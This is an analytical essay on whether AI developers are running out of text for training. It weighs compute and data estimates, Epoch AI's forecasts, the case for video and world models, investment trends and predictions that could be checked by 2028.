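In the same article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods.

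Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* supports this with an outside estimate that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Under the compute-optimal rule, if the saving applied equally to model size and data, a model of the same ability would need about 2.4 (√6) times less text each year. Developers have generally used such savings to build better models, so their total demand for text has not fallen in this way.

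Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "algorithmic progress" as anything that lowers the computation needed for a given ability, such as filtering training data. If Kaplan uses the term as broadly, the statement is compatible with better data having accounted for much of the progress.

Patel and Han tried to separate the gains from newer data from the gains from newer model recipes. They took a published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, with data accounting for two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale.

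Spread over six years, a 44-fold gain is only 1.9-fold a year, far below Epoch AI's sixfold. Part of the gap must come from reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han left out. They also used only public methods, and their largest runs were ten million times smaller than a run of 10²⁶ operations. They warn that many improvements in model design help only at large scale, by preventing failures that would otherwise make a big training run impossible.

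All the collections in this experiment were text. The 2019 one held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the later ones drew on the whole web with much better filters. The gain came from finding and selecting existing text, which yields less improvement as the unused part of the web shrinks.

Pretraining has not stalled yet, however. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, analyses the loss OpenAI published for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Radar Digital reports that progress on capability tests has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. OpenAI may have added much more code to its training data, which would lower the loss on code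 without helping as much elsewhere. Whatever the cause, one would not expect the loss to fall seven times faster if OpenAI had run out of data.

### What the missing figures could change

Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ operations allows a rough estimate of how much text a Claude model needed, but the estimate depends on the number of training tokens per parameter, r, which Anthropic does not disclose. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations, so D = √(rC/6).

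| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the compute-optimal ratio | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| 100 | 410 billion | 41 trillion |
| 2,000 | 91 billion | 180 trillion |

The last row follows Patel and Han's remark that leading models are up to 100 times overtrained. At 18 trillion tokens, Anthropic would have plenty of good web text left. At 180 trillion, it would be close to the upper estimate of usable text on the indexed web, and would almost certainly be repeating text or generating it. The published figure therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic has run short of text.

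The 10²⁶ bound is loose. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), it includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so pretraining alone used less. A reply on the same page points out that Kaplan was describing most of the year's models, and that the largest ones probably used more.

Companies guard information about their training data because it is valuable. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed from the published version most of what the evaluators had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The most useful findings about training data are likely to stay private for the same reason. willdepue expects this to matter more over time, as companies that once trained on much the same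 internet data buy exclusive collections.

The largest unknown is how much visual data Google has used. One percent of YouTube's footage, at one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, is about 22 trillion visual tokens. That is roughly fifteen times what Kimi K2.5 would have used if 10% of its training tokens were visual. Google could have trained Gemini on 22 trillion visual tokens or more without anyone outside the company knowing. If it also trained a matching model without the footage, it may already know whether training on video improves text ability at a scale no published experiment has reached.

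## Is video expected to drive the next stage of scaling?

Epoch AI, the group behind the best-known forecasts, expects developers to train on more video but isn't sure video will become a main source of progress. It treats images and video as one way to keep training runs growing until 2030, and model-generated text as another. Video's strongest supporters are mostly building world models for robots, factories and games. Their predictions are about machines that understand and act in the physical world, and hardly any concern how well models understand text.

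### The 2022 forecast

Epoch AI first forecast when developers would use up the available training data in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). The paper projected the growth of training sets in two ways, by extending the past trend and by calculating how much data future computing power would justify. The table gives the median year for each kind of data, with 90% intervals.

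| Data | Extending the past trend | From computing power |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

The team called its assumptions unrealistic. It had assumed that trends in data production and use would continue, and that nobody would find a much better way to learn from limited data. It had also spent less time on images than on text, and considered its image count a lower bound. After polling some of its members, it estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040.

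These dates assume that language models use up the text while separate vision models use up the images. The later date for images is therefore not evidence that a language model could switch to images when text runs out.

In June 2024 the team moved its estimate of when text would run out to between 2026 and 2032, partly because researchers had learned to get more from the data they already had, according to Fortune (2024).

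### How the 2024 range reaches 20 quadrillion tokens

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030, given limits on electrical power, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be possible, and that power would probably be the first limit.

Under the compute-optimal rule, a run of that size needs

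√(20 × 2 × 10²⁹ / 6) ≈ 820 trillion tokens

That is more than the 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, which Epoch AI calculates would support at most 8 × 10²⁸ operations. If the trend at the time continued, developers would reach that limit in about 2029. For training to keep growing until 2030, a large share of the data would have to come from sources other than web text.

Epoch AI's range for the total supply was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, rounded from 450 trillion and 23 quadrillion. Rearranged, the same rule gives C = 0.3D², so the unrounded figures support

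Low: 0.3 × (4.5 × 10¹⁴)² ≈ 6 × 10²⁸ operations

High: 0.3 × (2.3 × 10¹⁶)² ≈ 2 × 10³² operations

Because the computation a training run can use grows with the square of the data, a 50-fold uncertainty about data becomes a 2,600-fold uncertainty about computation. The low end of that range would not support the run that Epoch AI considered likely, while the high end would support one a thousand times larger.

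The high end depends on several favourable assumptions holding at once. The table shows their effect on text and visual data separately, in trillions of tokens. Epoch AI assumes that ten passes over the data are worth ten times as much as one. The last row instead uses the values that other researchers have measured, 7.8 times for text and 2.0 times for images.

| Step | Text | Images and video | Total |
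|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate of the stock | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Stock doubles by 2030 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Developers keep a fifth | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Ten passes, all as good as the first | 8,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| Ten passes, at measured values | 6,200 | 3,200 | 9,400 |

With realistic values for repetition, the total falls by more than half, and most of the loss is in visual data. The doubling is also high, since Epoch AI itself projected 50% growth in the indexed web by 2030. Epoch AI offered the example only as an illustration, and its published range comes from a simulation.

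Even the 3,200 trillion in the last row counts each image or second of video as 100 text tokens, regardless of how much a model learns from it. Epoch AI acknowledged that research on transfer between kinds of data was scarce and that visual data might not help with language. It still expected developers to expand audiovisual training for its own sake. To be conservative, it left synthetic data out of the range.

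### The 2025 forecast

In 2025, Epoch AI published the next forecast, *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI now expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the computation of the largest existing ones. It wrote that finding enough data might be challenging, but synthetic and multimodal data should make the problem "surmountable".

Epoch AI also raised its estimate of how much multimodal data could add. In 2024 it said such data would plausibly triple the supply, and in 2025 it said the data might increase the supply "10x or more". Epoch AI doesn't show the calculation, but counting more tokens per image and per second of video could account for the whole change. Multiplying 500 trillion tokens by ten means adding 4,500 trillion. Spread over 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, that is 225 tokens per image or second, close to the 255 that OpenAI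 charged for an image in 2024. Epoch AI's central guess in 2024 was 22. The higher estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Epoch AI had found more video or better evidence of its value.

Epoch AI reports that training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, developers would use up a tenfold increase in data in about two years and four months.

The forecast also depends on training on visual data improving valuable abilities about as much as training on text does. Epoch AI expects a large increase in multimodal data in the near term, because models are still worse at simple questions about pictures than at questions in text. It is unsure whether developers will keep adding such data once they have fixed that weakness.

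Epoch AI is more hopeful about synthetic data. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year, as much as Alibaba used to train Qwen3. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is thought to have generated trillions of tokens in training by practicing on only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems. Epoch AI says that if such training improves a wide range of abilities, a shortage of data may never limit general-purpose models.

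Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published a newer count of the world's images and video. Others still use its 2024 figures for text. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index repeats the range of 2026 to 2032, according to a commentary by Data Stewards, and willdepue uses the estimate of 300 trillion useful tokens.

### What supporters of video expect

Tong and colleagues write that high-quality text is nearly exhausted and is a lossy summary of the world anyway, while unlabelled video remains "largely untapped". They think pictures compete with text mainly because of unusual captions and poor model designs, both of which developers can change. They also expect the slight loss on unfamiliar kinds of text to shrink with more training.

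They expect multimodal models and world models to merge into systems that can reason about how physical things look and move. They call video complementary to text and don't claim that it can replace text for teaching a model language.

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, The Next Web reports. As evidence, he said that nobody had built a domestic robot or a car that could drive itself anywhere, and that no machine could do what a ten-year-old can. These examples are all physical, so they are better evidence that language models lack physical understanding than that they lack intelligence. A language model could become very good at mathematics or programming and still be unable to do any of these things.

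LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), is training models mainly on visual data. AMI says in a statement quoted by Singapore's Economic Development Board that its models will plan by predicting how situations develop and what results actions will have. LeCun expects the first uses to be in industry, such as controlling factories and engines. Success there would be good evidence that video can teach a model to control machines, but weak evidence that it can lead to general intelligence.

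Supporters also disagree about how models should learn from video. AMI's models predict an abstract description of a scene, while video generators learn to produce the frames themselves. If LeCun is right that a model can't learn well by predicting every pixel, training video generators on more footage will not be enough.

LeCun has a separate proposal, called Tapestry, for gaining access to more human knowledge. Countries, universities and companies would each train a model on their own private data and share only the resulting parameters, which a central server would average. This would address the limited supply of public data without depending on video.

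Fei-Fei Li, who created the image collection ImageNet and co-founded the world-model company World Labs, has a similar view to LeCun's. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, quotes her belief that "language alone isn't sufficient for model development". Her claim is about models in general, but World Labs works on understanding and generating three-dimensional scenes.

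Companies that began with video generation have narrower aims. Runway, for example, released the first open-weight version of its world model in September 2026, according to *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* (Shao, 2026). Alberto Taiuti, who co-founded the video company Luma AI and now runs Reactor, expects world models to generate places where developers can test robots. Video would then replace some of the work of building these simulations, which developers now do by hand, object by object.

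Some researchers have moved to world models because they lost confidence in language models. Louis Castricato was in the eighth year of studying language models when the work began to feel like a dead end, according to Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Such moves reflect researchers' expectations and don't show that language models have stopped improving.

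### Reasons to expect less

The best evidence against using video to improve text ability comes from controlled experiments. When Wu and colleagues replaced the pictures in training data with blanks, their models predicted ordinary text just as well. Villalobos and colleagues also doubted that visual data could prevent a shortage, but because they judged the existing supply too small. Neither team denies that models learn about pictures by training on them, so their results are compatible with most of what Tong, LeCun and Li predict.

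The computation required is a further obstacle. Yan and colleagues concluded that computing power, not the number of images, limits the training of image models. Training on the pictures in a video takes roughly 75 to 120 times as much computation as training on a transcript of continuous speech. If the largest computing budgets keep growing fourfold a year, they will grow a hundredfold in a little over three years. But developers could use the same computation for larger language models or reinforcement learning, and they already know that both work.

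Limited access may also keep any one developer from using more than a fraction of the world's video. Google controls YouTube, and owners of smaller collections have become reluctant to sell. General Intuition, which trains AI agents on video game recordings, rejected a $500 million offer from OpenAI for its footage, according to *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026). It has access to about 2 billion clips a year. The rejected offer suggests that OpenAI values this kind of video highly and that developers won't always be able to buy it.

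The success of reinforcement learning and synthetic data makes the need for video less urgent. willdepue, who credits reinforcement learning with giving developers more time, wants them to collect new data deliberately. In the same post, he observes that models do worst in fields that the web covers poorly and where data is private, expensive or not digitized. Physical work fits that description. This supports paying for recordings of plumbers and surgeons, but it is a weaker reason to train on everything people have posted to YouTube.

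In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers the objection that AI would need millions of step-by-step records of every job, which might take decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow rapid progress but not stop it. If that is right, AI could advance quickly before anyone had gathered enough video of physical work.

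Supporters of video have a good reply to the argument from reinforcement learning. That method needs a way to check the model's attempts, and checking whether a robot has folded a shirt requires a real shirt or a convincing simulation. A world model trained on video could provide the simulation, so the two approaches may depend on each other. For now, even the best video generators break simple laws of mechanics too often to check attempts reliably.

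### What investors and companies are doing

World-model companies raised or sought large sums in 2026. In March, AMI raised $1.03 billion at less than three months old, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). Odyssey raised $310 million in June at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*, 2026). In September, researchers who had worked on DeepMind's Genie world models were in talks to raise up to $700 million for a new company, Emulate (Dina, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, 2026).

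In the largest deal, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. AMD hopes to close the purchase by the end of the year and use World Labs' knowledge in designing its chips.

These sums are evidence of what investors expect, but some investors have other reasons to spend. Nvidia, which invested in both AMI and Reactor, sells the chips that world models run on, so it could profit from heavy use of these models even if they never improved a language model. Spending on language models is also far larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the computing bill in Anthropic's draft stock market filing at $750 billion, about 90 times the price of World Labs, although a computing bill and a company's price aren't directly comparable.

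Few products have appeared yet. AMI's Michael Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. World Labs has shown game environments, film effects and uses in robotics, but these look more like demonstrations than an established business. Reactor says film studios and streaming services have active projects on its platform. Those customers need video itself, so their interest is only weak evidence that the technology will be useful for robots, and it doesn't indicate whether video can replace text as training data.

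### How the forecasts have done

The 2022 forecast was right about the amount of high-quality text but wrong about what would happen once training sets exceeded it. They passed the estimated supply by 2024 and kept growing, because filtered web pages turned out to be good enough. Villalobos and colleagues had expected a shortage to encourage researchers to find better ways of using data, and they named filtering low-quality sources as one possibility.

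The forecast for public text as a whole can't be tested yet. The period it covers, 2026 to 2032, has only just begun, and the largest disclosed training sets are still far smaller than the estimated supply.

Epoch AI's forecast of computing power is easier to check. At fourfold growth a year, starting from the 4 × 10²⁵ operations used for Meta's largest model of 2024, a 2026 model would use 6.4 × 10²⁶. Starting from the 2 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-4 in 2023, it would use 1.3 × 10²⁷. Parekh, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is between the two projections, so the trend has held.

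The same trend gives a rough date for the text shortage. A compute-optimal run of 10²⁷ operations uses about 58 trillion tokens, and the number doubles each year:

| Year | Operations | Compute-optimal tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 58 |
| 2027 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 115 |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 230 |
| 2029 | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 460 |

Demand passes 300 trillion tokens between 2028 and 2029, slightly later than the median forecast of 2028. Overtraining would bring the date forward, while reinforcement learning would delay it because it uses computation but little human text.

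Epoch AI's expectations for visual data have been partly met. Companies have invested in audiovisual models for their own sake, as it expected. But visual data has not come close to tripling the supply of training data for any general-purpose language model whose developer has described its training. Kimi K2.5's training data, for example, was probably about 5% visual. The 2025 forecast was more accurate about synthetic data, which some developers now use in large amounts.

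The remaining predictions from 2022 can't be settled yet. Developers have described using only a small part of the world's images, which is consistent with the predicted shortage in the 2030s or later. Growth in training has not slowed, but the predicted 20% chance of a slowdown covers the period up to 2040.

### What could be checked by 2028

Few supporters or sceptics of video have attached dates to their claims, so most of these tests are inferences from their arguments.

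A large developer could answer much of the question about text by repeating the blank-picture experiment with video and perhaps 10 trillion tokens of text. Tong and colleagues' argument implies that adding raw video would not worsen a model's performance on text, even unfamiliar text. Wu and colleagues' results imply that blank frames would work as well as real ones. Both predictions could be right. Video would count as a replacement for text only if real frames lowered text loss by about as much as additional text would.

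The contents of the largest training sets will also be informative. If computing power continues its trend, the largest training runs of 2028 will need about 230 trillion tokens. For Epoch AI's 2024 scenario to hold, visual data would have to make up a much larger share of such a set than it does now. If developers instead fill the gap with synthetic text, or spend most of the additional computation on reinforcement learning, willdepue's account will look more plausible. Developers could provide this evidence by publishing their training mixtures, although the largest American companies probably won't.

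If LeCun is right, AMI's models should be controlling industrial equipment better than systems based on language models, and language-based robots should still struggle with housework. A robot built on a language model that could clean and cook in unfamiliar homes would be strong evidence against his view, unless it had learned most of its skills from video. In laboratory tests so far, neither RoboJEPA nor the language-based π0.5 has clearly outperformed the other.

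If companies want to test robots in generated worlds, a robot should succeed as often in a generated kitchen as in a real one. The models that generate these worlds should also pass tests of basic mechanics, such as those in *Principia*, without special training.
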